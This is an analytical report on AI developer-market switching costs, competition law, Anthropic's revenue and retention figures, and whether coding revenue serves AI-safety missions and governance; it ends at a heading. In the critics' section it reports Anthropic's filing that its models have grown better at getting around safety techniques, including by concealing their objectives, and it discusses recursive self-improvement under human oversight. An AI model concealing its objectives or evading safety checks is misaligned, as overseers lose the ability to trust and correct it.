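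Anthropic used to depend heavily on a few buyers. When its annualized revenue was about $4 billion, two customers supplied $1.2 billion of it, according to a report by The Information cited in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but nobody has confirmed this. In the first nine months of 2026, McEachran reports, no customer accounted for more than 10 percent of revenue, and the top five together supplied about 25 percent. In the third quarter alone, the top five supplied 21 percent, according to Sacra.

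If the investors guessed right, Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025 competed with Claude Code, and weakening them would have been very expensive. It would be cheaper now because Anthropic has diversified. That makes Anthropic safer as a business, but it also removes one of the better reasons for toolmakers to expect fair treatment.

### What the law allows

Contracts with toolmakers usually favor the model supplier. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product, including by training competing AI models. OpenAI and Google also restrict the use of their models to develop competitors. A narrow ban on training protects a company from having its model copied, but Anthropic's wording is much broader and, taken literally, could cover almost any coding agent that runs on Claude. Anthropic enforced the ban against OpenAI but has promised Cursor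 more capacity, so in practice a toolmaker depends on Anthropic's willingness to overlook the competition.

Competition law offers toolmakers limited help. In the United States, even a monopolist can generally choose its customers. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a ski company that had ended a long-standing joint ticket with a smaller rival and seemed willing to lose money to hurt that rival. OpenAI's break with Cursor after nearly four years looks a little like this. But in *Trinko* (2004) the Court placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability, and a toolmaker would first have to prove monopoly power.

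That would be difficult. In Besanson's figures for the business API market in early 2026, Anthropic has 32 percent of usage, OpenAI 25 percent and Google 20 percent. A toolmaker could argue for a narrower market, such as models good enough to run a coding agent, but it would still have to explain why the other two companies' models wouldn't be adequate substitutes.

EU law gives these customers somewhat more protection. Article 102 of the EU treaty bans abuse of a dominant position, though dominance is unlikely below a 40 percent market share under the European Commission's guidance. Under the *Bronner* ruling of 1998, a dominant company normally has to supply a competitor only if the competitor can't do business without the product. In February 2025 the EU's top court relaxed this test in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars. It held that refusing access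 to a platform can be an abuse even if competitors can do business without it, provided the owner built the platform for other companies to use. A model API seems to fit that description. The court also accepted security as a possible justification for refusing access, so a dominant AI company could defend a cutoff on safety grounds, but it would have to show that the risk was real.

Besanson would go further and require the suppliers most able to discriminate against outside customers to give them roughly the same quality of service as their own products get. These suppliers would also have to publish their reasons for reserving a model for selected partners, because a restriction adopted for safety can also give those partners a commercial advantage.

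The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, has rules on switching between providers of "data processing services". It defines these as digital services that give customers on-demand access to a shared, scalable pool of computing resources. The definition doesn't mention AI models, but a hosted model API seems to fit it, especially one that stores conversations and files. A provider could still argue that it sells answers, not access to computers. In November 2025, the Commission proposed easing the rules for some older contracts, mainly those for custom-built services or with smaller providers, but the main model APIs fit neither category.

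Under the Act, a provider can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch, and must normally complete its part of the switch within 30 days. It must let customers export their data, and from January 12, 2027, it can't charge them for switching. The Act doesn't count early termination penalties as switching charges, so it may do little for a company that wants to leave a multi-year contract with a minimum spend. Providers can also withhold trade secrets, which probably include encrypted reasoning and the inner workings of a fine-tuned model.

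If the furniture shop were in Europe and had lost its conversation IDs, the Act should entitle it to the 40,000 conversations anyway. It would still have to rewrite its prompt and rerun its tests, because the Act requires equivalent results only for basic computing infrastructure. Constantin adds that the rules protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them. Cursor's 76 days came from its contract with OpenAI, and a toolmaker on standard terms may get less time.

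## How often developers actually switch

The EU's switching rules matter most if many customers want to leave their AI provider but can't. There seems to be no public count of these customers, or of those who do leave. The evidence is indirect: usage figures from one marketplace, financial figures from Anthropic's share sale, a few surveys and some accounts by people who switched.

### Three model releases on OpenRouter

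*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examines what happened to competing models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, when three new models came out. These were Google's cheap and fast Gemini 2.0 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Google's more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fradkin, an economist at Boston University, used OpenRouter's public pages to record how many tokens each model processed every day from January 11 to April 11, 2025. The final data cover 249 models.

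Usage of all three models jumped at release and settled within a few weeks, even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first Gemini model to lead many benchmarks. Developers on OpenRouter were willing to try a company's new model before the company had a long record of success.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly took usage from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but usage of GPT-4o and DeepSeek's models didn't visibly change. Neither Gemini release obviously reduced usage of any comparable model. Fradkin concludes that Claude models mostly replace each other, while the Gemini models brought new demand.

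The second half of that conclusion is shaky because OpenRouter was growing so fast. Its total traffic rose from around 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion in the three months. A model that handled a steady 20 billion tokens a day would have a flat line on a chart even as its share fell from 40 percent to 8 percent, and some of the newcomers might have picked it if Gemini hadn't been there. Some newcomers may also have switched from a provider outside OpenRouter, which would look like new demand. Fradkin acknowledges that the method assumes a release doesn't draw people to OpenRouter or away from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an especially awkward test because the early version was free but had usage limits too tight for people to move all their work to it.

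Fradkin also found that apps use a mix of models. The two largest apps in the data were the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, with 315 billion and 232 billion tokens in the week before April 11. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model in both, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second. These figures show that developers disagreed about which model was best for coding, but not how many individual developers used more than one. The figures for Cline could look the same if some users only ever chose Claude and others only Gemini.

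Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more usage than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it cost more ($3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25) and scored lower on Aider's coding benchmark (60.4 percent without extended reasoning, compared with 72.9 percent). That is hard to explain if every developer shops around. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities the benchmark missed, that its brand may have helped, or that coding tools may have worked better with it. Only the last explanation closely resembles a switching cost, and the toolmaker would bear it.

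### Why OpenRouter's customers are unusually mobile

A developer on OpenRouter can try any of hundreds of models by changing the model name, and has no discounted Claude or ChatGPT subscription to give up. OpenRouter's users also chose to use a router, presumably because they wanted to choose between models. Fradkin's data leave out people who use ChatGPT directly, and Cursor either doesn't use OpenRouter or doesn't disclose it. Much of the traffic comes from programming tools and from apps where people chat with fictional characters.

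OpenRouter is therefore a poor guide to how often a typical company switches, and probably shows something close to the upper limit. It can still help explain why customers stay with a model. Changing formats takes these customers almost no work, so when they stay with an expensive model, the format can't be the reason.

More recent figures suggest that a leading position there doesn't last. In Fradkin's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet processed more input tokens per day than any other model. According to Sacra, Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth by tokens in the week ending August 18, 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third, at a time when OpenAI was cutting its API prices aggressively. But Opus 5's rank doesn't show Anthropic's overall position, because the company also sold several other models. Tokens are also a bad measure of revenue, since a model that costs ten times as much as another earns twice as much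 from a fifth of the tokens.

Customers outside OpenRouter change models quickly too, at least when they stay with the same company. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September 2026 supplied more than 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which is over $13.5 billion. This looks like the move from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 on a much larger scale. The testing and prompt work that a new model requires evidently didn't keep most of the spending on older models.

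Some of these customers had little choice, because Anthropic retires models with about 60 days' notice. Others probably followed a tool's default setting. But newer models can also bring large gains. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with Opus 5, according to Rijo. Savings like that give customers a reason to wait for their own provider's next model.

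### Paying eight times as much

The earlier figure that closed models kept about 80 percent of tokens from May to September 2025 also comes from OpenRouter. Taboga gives average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open-weight models. These imply that closed models were about eight times as expensive, though Taboga describes them as six times as expensive. At those prices, closed models received roughly 97 percent of the money spent.

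Since these customers could switch by changing a name, they must have had other reasons to pay. One is that the price of a token is a poor guide to the price of a finished job. Taboga compares several models from July 2026 by the cost of running them through a set of tests from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 are open-weight models from Chinese companies.

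| Model | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens per second | Cost of the whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | 176.8 | $712 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | 32.9 | $2,437 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | 68.7 | $3,443 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | 57.6 | $3,753 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | 73.4 | $5,631 |

Kimi K3 costs half as much per output token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but running the tests with it cost only 29 percent less because it generated about 130 million tokens, compared with about 63 million for the median model.

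Kimi K3 is also slow. The example Claude Code session from earlier has 5,300 tokens of output, which Fable 5 would write in about 72 seconds and Kimi K3 in about 161. Over 40 sessions a day, that adds 59 minutes. If a developer who costs $100 an hour sits idle for a quarter of that time, the loss is about $25, slightly more than the whole day's tokens would cost on Opus 5.5. This assumes that both models write the same amount, which favors Kimi.

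GLM-5.2 is the fastest and second-cheapest model in Taboga's comparison, so speed can't explain why anyone would turn it down. Before Kimi K3 came out, GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed model by about five points on Artificial Analysis' index, and that gap could easily matter more than the savings. The example developer spends $22 a day on tokens, the same as the cost of 13 minutes of a programmer's time, so cleaning up after one failed job could cost more than a free model would save all day.

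Some companies may also refuse to send their code to a supplier in China, even if they don't object to the model itself. Sacra notes that US companies such as Fireworks AI offer Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and don't retain customers' data. Moonshot also temporarily stopped taking new subscribers after Kimi K3's release because demand exceeded its capacity, so some people who stayed with a US provider that month may have been trying to leave.

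The 80 percent figure also omits usage outside OpenRouter. Anyone can run an open-weight model without going through a marketplace. Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and OpenRouter's public figures include none of that usage. They also exclude the very large direct sales of Claude and GPT, so the true share of closed models in coding could be higher or lower than 80 percent.

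Habit may still play a part, since plenty of developers probably never tested a cheap model on their own work.

### What 900 percent retention means

Anthropic's filing reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which sounds like very strong evidence of lock-in. It means that last year's customers, as a group, now spend about nine times what they spent then, even after accounting for those who cut their spending or left.

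A company could reach that number while losing many of its customers. Suppose ten businesses each spent $10,000 on Claude last year, or $100,000 in total. This year, four of them leave for OpenAI. The other six start using coding agents and spend $150,000 each on Claude, or $900,000 in total. Revenue retention is 900 percent, even though 40 percent of the customers left.

The six businesses that stayed may not be especially loyal either. If each also spends $250,000 with OpenAI, Claude's share of their spending has fallen from 100 percent to 37.5 percent, but net revenue retention doesn't change. In a market growing this fast, net revenue retention mostly measures growth. If the same four businesses had left and the other six had kept their spending on Claude flat, it would have been 60 percent.

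Lorica reads Anthropic's figure similarly, as the result of customers expanding from small starting points. Sacra puts the company's total revenue at $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, 13 times as much as a year earlier. If Anthropic calculated retention for all customers over the same months, the previous year's customers would account for about nine-thirteenths of that revenue and newer customers for the rest.

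Even professional investors misjudged this. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, used a retention estimate of 140 percent a few months before the filing. It also contrasted Anthropic with consumer AI businesses, where retention is "behavioral rather than contractual". But Anthropic's retention turned out to be mostly behavioral too. Kahn reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use.

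Anthropic's push for multi-year contracts hasn't changed this yet. The value of its signed but undelivered business grew to $13.8 billion by the end of September, according to Sacra, but fell from 93 percent of quarterly revenue in June to 81 percent in September.

The filing also contains better evidence that leaving may become harder. Among customers who spend more than $100,000 a year, the share using both Anthropic's developer platform and at least one of its first-party tools rose from about 30 percent to over half. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers of that size, so this would be around 6,000 companies. To leave completely, one of them would have to move its own software, as the furniture shop did, and retrain its programmers.

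A company can use Claude in a support agent while its developers use Codex. A business that is pleased with one product will often buy another, so the overlap in customers would have grown even if switching took no money or effort. The overlap is useful to investors as a measure of how much more customers would have to replace, but it doesn't show how many want to switch.

Anthropic estimates that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.5 percent of third-quarter revenue, according to Sacra. Competition and cheaper computing are both likely reasons. The cuts may suggest that customers aren't locked in, but the theory of switching costs also predicts low prices in a growing market. A price increase after growth slows would be more informative about lock-in.

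The slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter suggests how customers respond when a provider's models fall behind. Mowshowitz attributes it partly to a period when the practical quality of Anthropic's models was weaker relative to OpenAI's, and says people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Customers' concerns about data retention with Fable and a seasonal dip in use may also have contributed. Revenue still grew by 47 percent, so customers did not leave en masse. They may have kept their existing work on Claude and given more of their new work to other providers.

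Many developers disliked Opus 4.8, even though PitchBook credited it with 69.2 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software, against 58.6 percent for GPT-5.5. A year earlier, in early 2025, developers had preferred a Claude model that trailed on a coding benchmark. It is therefore risky to assume that customers who stay with a lower-scoring model are locked in.

### What users report

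Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users of AI chat assistants in late 2025. Among the 170 who gave complete answers about how many assistants they used, 82.4 percent had used at least two in the past six months and 52.9 percent had used three or more. The average was 2.83. The paper concludes that users treat these products as interchangeable and that switching costs are negligible.

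The sample isn't representative. The researchers found people mainly through technology forums on Reddit and through professional networks, and nearly 80 percent used AI almost every day. Only 28 percent were developers. The questions were also about chat assistants, which people can try for free and without rewriting software. Someone who used Gemini for a week in August and went back to ChatGPT would count as a user of both.

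Far more people also seem to have tried a second assistant than to have made it their main one. Of the 237 respondents the researchers included in these comparisons, 59 had used Claude, but only 14 said they had switched to it from another primary assistant. For Gemini, 113 had used it and 21 said they had switched. These aren't exact rates because not everyone finished the survey.

First choices also appear to matter. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who came to it from a competitor. Awan and colleagues attribute this to habit and a tendency to stay with the default. The gap could also exist because people who switch assistants are harder to please. Either way, a person can have accounts with three providers and still do nearly everything with one.

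Awan and colleagues also cite two surveys closer to the developer market. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked nearly 2,000 US technology workers in early 2025 which models they used. Of these workers, 82 percent used ChatGPT, 29 percent used Gemini and 16 percent used Claude, while 91 percent used at least one model. The shares for the three products add up to 127 percent, so the average user had at least 1.4 models. That is much lower than 2.83, and probably closer to the real average for ordinary technology workers at the time.

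For the other survey, which covered companies, the investment firm Menlo Ventures asked 150 technical leaders in mid-2025 about their AI suppliers. It found that most organizations ran several models at once and that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in its share of the business market. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so some caution is in order, but a market leader can't lose its place in a couple of years unless customers can direct their spending elsewhere. The change in rank doesn't show whether companies moved old projects to Claude or just started new ones on it.

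Personal accounts, such as the tombedor.dev post about moving to Codex, tend to make switching sound easy. They show that a quick move is possible, but they are weak evidence of how common it is, because someone who switches in an afternoon is more likely to write about it than a company that abandons a migration after three weeks of failed tests.

### Which customers can leave

Individual developers lose the least by switching. Sacra reports that Anthropic has about 40 million customers below the $100,000 level, and that they supplied 26 percent of its revenue over the year to September 2026. That is about $230 each, slightly less than the price of a year of Claude Pro. For a programmer who costs $100 an hour, a second $20 subscription costs as much as 12 minutes of work, so many can keep two tools and use whichever is better that month. Their main obstacle is probably habit, along with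 losing the subscription discount if they want to use Claude in a different harness.

Teams are harder to judge because none of these sources reports how many switch. A team has to convert its shared hooks and permissions and agree on a date. The fifty-developer company's $50,000 switching cost is enough to outweigh a small price difference, but not a model that stays clearly better for most of a year. OpenAI evidently thought such costs were worth covering when it offered businesses two free months of Codex. A team can also avoid a single expensive move by starting a few people on the new tool and adding others when they have time.

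Large enterprises face the most obstacles, including security reviews, negotiated contracts and software spread across many departments. They also spend far more. Anthropic's customers above $100,000 a year spent an average of about $2.2 million each. The furniture shop's move cost $18,000, so an average customer in that group would have to move about 120 such agents before the switch cost as much as a year of Claude. A large customer also rarely needs to leave all at once. It can build its next project on GPT and keep existing ones on Claude, which outsiders would see as slower growth at Anthropic rather than a lost customer.

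Companies that build products on an API can shift the most money with a single decision. Each has to test a new model carefully, because its customers will blame it for mistakes, but it only has to do this once for all of them. Competition from its model supplier may also give it a stronger reason to switch than price. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered the same market with Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. The lawyers who use Spellbook didn't have to open an OpenAI account or learn a new tool.

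## Whether developer revenue serves the mission

Customers like Spellbook can take their money to a competitor, so Anthropic and OpenAI have to put a lot of staff and computing power into keeping them. Both companies justify the effort by what the revenue makes possible. Their argument comes down to five claims:

1. Good safety research requires frontier models.
2. Building frontier models requires a great deal of revenue.
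3. Software developers can supply much of that revenue.
4. A leading company can raise safety standards across the industry.
5. Selling AI widely spreads its benefits.

The claim about developers is clearly true of Anthropic, which probably got well over a fifth of its revenue from coding in early 2026. The other four are harder to establish.

### What safety research needs

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons for working on the largest models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods fail on small models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge the answer. Anthropic also expects that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people working with them will be able to prove it. OpenAI similarly argues in its charter that it must be "on the cutting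 edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society.

A researcher can use a frontier model without selling one, though. Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Researchers can also learn a lot about a model from outside the company that built it, as when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025. But outsiders can usually only send requests to a model. To retrain it or study its inner workings, they need a copy of it, which in practice means using an open-weight model that trails the best closed ones. The case for frontier models is therefore strongest for problems that only the newest models have, and nobody yet knows how many there are.

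According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, Anthropic's first institutional funding round raised $124 million in 2021. In the second quarter of 2026, the company spent roughly $5.5 billion on compute and infrastructure, or about $61 million a day, so the whole round would have covered two days of that spending. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), lawyers who helped design Anthropic's governance, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders believed the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales.

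Most developer revenue pays for staying at the frontier, and safety research is only one use of a frontier model. Mowshowitz calculates from the S-1 that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. That would cover almost six years of compute at the second quarter's rate, but only about a sixth of Anthropic's future compute commitments. Mowshowitz puts those commitments at roughly $800 billion, well above the $475 billion of cloud purchases that Kahn counts. Anthropic could employ its safety researchers for a long time without selling another subscription, but it needs subscription revenue to keep building bigger models as fast as it has planned.

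### Raising standards and spreading benefits

Anthropic's supporters hope for what they call a "race to the top", in which a safety-minded company does well and its competitors copy its precautions. There is some evidence for this. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more capable models. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

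Anthropic had very little revenue in 2023, so whatever influence it had on those documents didn't depend on selling much to developers. Writing a policy is also easier than keeping to it when a competitor is ahead. Andy Matuschak, a software researcher, complains in public notes on *Core views* that Anthropic never explains why other labs would take notice of its safety work. OpenAI's push to catch up in coding shows that other labs do take notice of its sales.

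Developers benefit from the tools they pay for, and so do the people who use their software. But OpenAI promises in its charter to benefit all of humanity, which includes people who never buy anything from an AI company. About 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from fewer than 12,000 large customers. That figure doesn't measure how many people benefit, since one large customer's app might help millions. Still, Anthropic warns investors that AI has the "potential to concentrate power and wealth", in a passage quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A cheap open-weight model may do more to widen access than a $100 subscription.

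### Coding as a route to general intelligence

AI researchers spend much of their time writing software, so a better coding agent speeds up AI research as well as customers' work. A company that builds one is therefore arguably pursuing its product and its mission at once. In *Core views*, Anthropic said that code models were already making its researchers more productive, and that it expected the resulting feedback loop to speed up AI progress.

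Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. Research has probably sped up much less than that. Suppose writing code takes half the time in a research project, and an agent makes that half eight times as fast. The project then takes

0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8 = 0.56

of its original time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. If coding took 80 percent of the time, research would go 3.3 times as fast. Even these figures assume that eight times as much code is eight times as useful.

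For bigger gains, agents would also have to choose the experiments and interpret the results. Taken far enough, this leads to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic also calls this "closing the loop", and says it hasn't happened and isn't inevitable. According to Mowshowitz, closing the loop is still the core business plan in Anthropic's S-1, where the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

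Anthropic added stronger language when it amended the filing on November 2. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), the company told investors it might soon reach the point that its Responsible Scaling Policy defines as a drastic, AI-driven acceleration of progress. It based this on internal measurements and expectations for its next models, and said no existing model had reached that point. It also admitted that it had failed to notice some large accelerations in its own research as they happened. Anthropic said it didn't intend to let Claude develop frontier models by itself without meaningful human oversight, and was considering a policy change to guarantee this. In June, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (2026), it had urged AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown.

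All this gives a company pursuing AGI a good reason to build coding agents but not much reason to sell them, since its researchers would benefit just as much from an agent kept in-house. Customers do provide money and a steady supply of hard problems, but they also want spending limits, corporate logins and support staff, which don't bring the company closer to AGI.

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's leaders also planned to refocus the company on coding and business customers. Later that month, OpenAI said it would close Sora, its video app. The change fits OpenAI's definition of AGI, but Anthropic's success in coding would have been enough to prompt it, and OpenAI kept its consumer chatbot.

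### The critics' case

Some critics think products take people and computing power away from safety research. The best-known example is OpenAI, which in July 2023 set up a team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything close to the promised computing power.

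That is fairly direct evidence from someone in a position to know, though the product competing for computing power at the time was mainly ChatGPT. It also counts against the claim that revenue pays for safety research, because OpenAI's revenue was growing very fast in those months and the team still couldn't get what the company had promised it.

Other critics object to the research itself. They think AI that speeds up AI research is the main danger, and that a company that sells coding agents to pay for this research is financing the problem. They can cite Anthropic's filing for support. Nolan quotes its statement that Claude models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and its warning that misaligned behavior could undermine that work. Safety researchers would then be relying on the models they are supposed to check. Anthropic also says its models have become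 better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

Critics who worry about diverted resources want fewer chips used to serve customers and more used to run experiments. Those who worry about acceleration might prefer to keep the chips on customer work, such as fixing login pages, as long as the profits don't pay for a more powerful Claude.

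A rough calculation shows what Anthropic's side has to prove. Imagine that the world is five years from AI that can build its own successor, and that Anthropic's participation brings this forward by one year. Safety researchers then have four years instead of five. For the trade to be worthwhile, Anthropic's money and models must make safety research at least 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 times as productive over that time. In general, with T years left and d years lost, the work must go at least

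T ÷ (T − d)

times as fast. A 25 percent gain seems achievable. But if only two years are left and the company's participation costs one of them, safety research has to go twice as fast. The argument for participating therefore gets harder to sustain as recursive self-improvement approaches, and Anthropic told investors in November that its own threshold might be close.

Anthropic could reasonably reply that if the worst problems appear only in near-human systems, a year of safety research on those systems could be worth several years of earlier work. It could also say that its competitors would have moved just as fast without it, which would make d close to zero. Both replies are hard to check, and that estimate of d is especially doubtful now that OpenAI is working hard to catch up with Anthropic's coding tools.

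Each successful product gives a safety-minded company more money and influence, so the company can always justify selling another. A company that follows this reasoning long enough can end up organized around sales while still citing its mission to justify them. Critics can make this argument without doubting anyone's sincerity. Matuschak makes a related complaint that *Core views* should have explained at length why Anthropic's founders, investors and employees would resist the enormous incentives they will all face to accelerate.

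*Core views* says Anthropic should change course if safety turns out to be practically unsolvable. Its job would then be to sound the alarm and help prevent dangerous systems from being built. Anthropic promises to act as if safety may be unsolvable until it has enough evidence that it isn't. But *Core views* also says the signs may be "sudden and hard to spot", and that everything might look fine until very powerful systems exist. This leaves the company a lot of room to decide that it doesn't yet have enough evidence to change course.

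Holding back a model has also become more expensive. When Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, it had few customers and small bills. It now has huge compute commitments, and it would still have to pay for most of them if it withdrew its best coding model for a year on safety grounds. This seems to be the critics' strongest point, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

The mission can also help sales and hiring. Cautious companies may prefer a supplier with a reputation for care, and talented researchers may accept a job they would refuse elsewhere. 凤凰网 mentions the skeptics' view that a prospectus is partly promotional, so a warning that Claude may soon improve itself could also be meant to impress investors. Anthropic's statements about its purpose are therefore weak evidence of what it will do, and decisions that require it to give something up are better evidence.

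### Money refused, money given away and people who left

Anthropic's clearest recent example of turning down money was its refusal to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, because those would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

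The military contract was worth up to $200 million, about 4 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The indirect losses could be much larger, since Anthropic warns that the dispute may lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. This is good evidence that the company will accept losses for a principle. It is weaker evidence about coding tools, because the dispute concerned what one customer could do with Claude, not whether to withhold a model that thousands of software companies are waiting for.

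Anthropic's founders have also limited their personal gain. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic has put about 5 percent of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund, a stake that would be worth around $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation analysts expected before the share sale. The pledges give the founders less reason to be greedy, but they still have a reason to want a higher share price, and the fund would benefit from one too.

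Staff departures are harder to interpret. Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic suggests that at least one well-informed person thought Anthropic took safety more seriously. But in February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that people there constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. Sharma didn't blame a particular product, and people leave demanding jobs for many reasons.

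Spending on safety would be a better test, but there seems to be no public figure for either company, and an official one could mislead. Anthropic counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that the technique also makes products more pleasant to use. A safety budget that included it could grow every year while funding only work that customers already wanted. Spending on safety work with no commercial use, and the share of computing power that work receives, would be more informative.

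### Who could overrule a profitable decision

Public benefit status allows directors to turn down profit for the mission but gives outsiders little power to make them do it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over the directors' duty to balance interests. At a listed company, they need to own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A member of the public harmed by an unsafe model would have no such claim. A company can also change its stated purpose. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic's 2021 certificate referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions use different wording.

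Both companies have therefore given extra powers to bodies that are supposed to protect the mission.

| Who | Formal power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No authority over daily management or strategy |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | Cast 50.1% of votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors | Do not choose the trust's directors |
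| Anthropic's public shareholders | Share the other 49.9% of votes | Cannot outvote the founders |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints every director of the company, and its safety committee can veto safety-related decisions | Nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board |

Anthropic's trust has no owners or beneficiaries in the usual sense. Its trustees serve one-year terms, choose their own successors and have no financial stake in the company. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees can request information from Anthropic, and the company must give them advance notice of certain major actions. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organization. The other trustees are a national security expert, a former head of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, and one seat is empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

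The trust doesn't approve individual product decisions (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so to stop a release, the trustees would have to work through the directors they elect. Those directors may not always hold a majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the trust had filled only three of its four seats in early October, leaving a board of six. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted to release it, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have broken the tie. The trust could have prevented this by filling its fourth seat, which had been vacant since May.

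The founders' power comes from one special share. It carries no right to profits, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. If a majority of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the group for 90 days. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The board also has a safety and risk committee of two of the trust's directors.

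Shareholders can also overrule the trust. Its 2023 design let a large enough majority of them change or end it without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Harvard law professor Jesse Fried calls this a useful restraint, because trustees who fear removal won't push investors too far. The article appeared in June, before the S-1 became public. Mowshowitz reads the filing as giving this power to the founders and employees together. Public shareholders clearly can't outvote the founders, so Wall Street's veto now looks weak and the founders' position looks very strong.

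Investors can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and pay staff. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that public markets will push the company to make Claude Code cheaper to run before making it more capable. Critics who fear faster AI research might welcome that.

The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* reports that the attorneys general of Delaware and California approved OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, and Gioino reports that they require the OpenAI Foundation to focus on safety and security. The Foundation's veto is formally more direct than any power Anthropic's trust has. But the Foundation's board overlaps with the company's, so the people who approve a product plan may later have to veto it to protect the mission. Jesse Fried also expects that if investors dislike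 the structure, OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement.

There seems to be no public case of Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee blocking a profitable decision. They may have done so privately, or executives may have dropped plans they expected to be blocked. The military dispute doesn't show whether the trust would block one, because Anthropic's management made that decision itself and nobody had to overrule it.

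The closest thing to a test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, so the board reinstated Altman, and the directors most concerned about safety left. Gioino compares this with the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors in 2021 ended a license to sell its products in Israel. The parent company, Unilever, responded by giving the licensee permanent rights there.

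OpenAI's board had the legal authority to fire Altman, and no shareholder vote reversed its decision. The board backed down because the staff threatened to leave, and the company was worth little without them. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they also have a limited vote. Many joined because they worry about AI, so they might support an expensive delay, but part of the cost would be a fall in the value of their own shares.

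## Whether high switching costs lead to more safety or less

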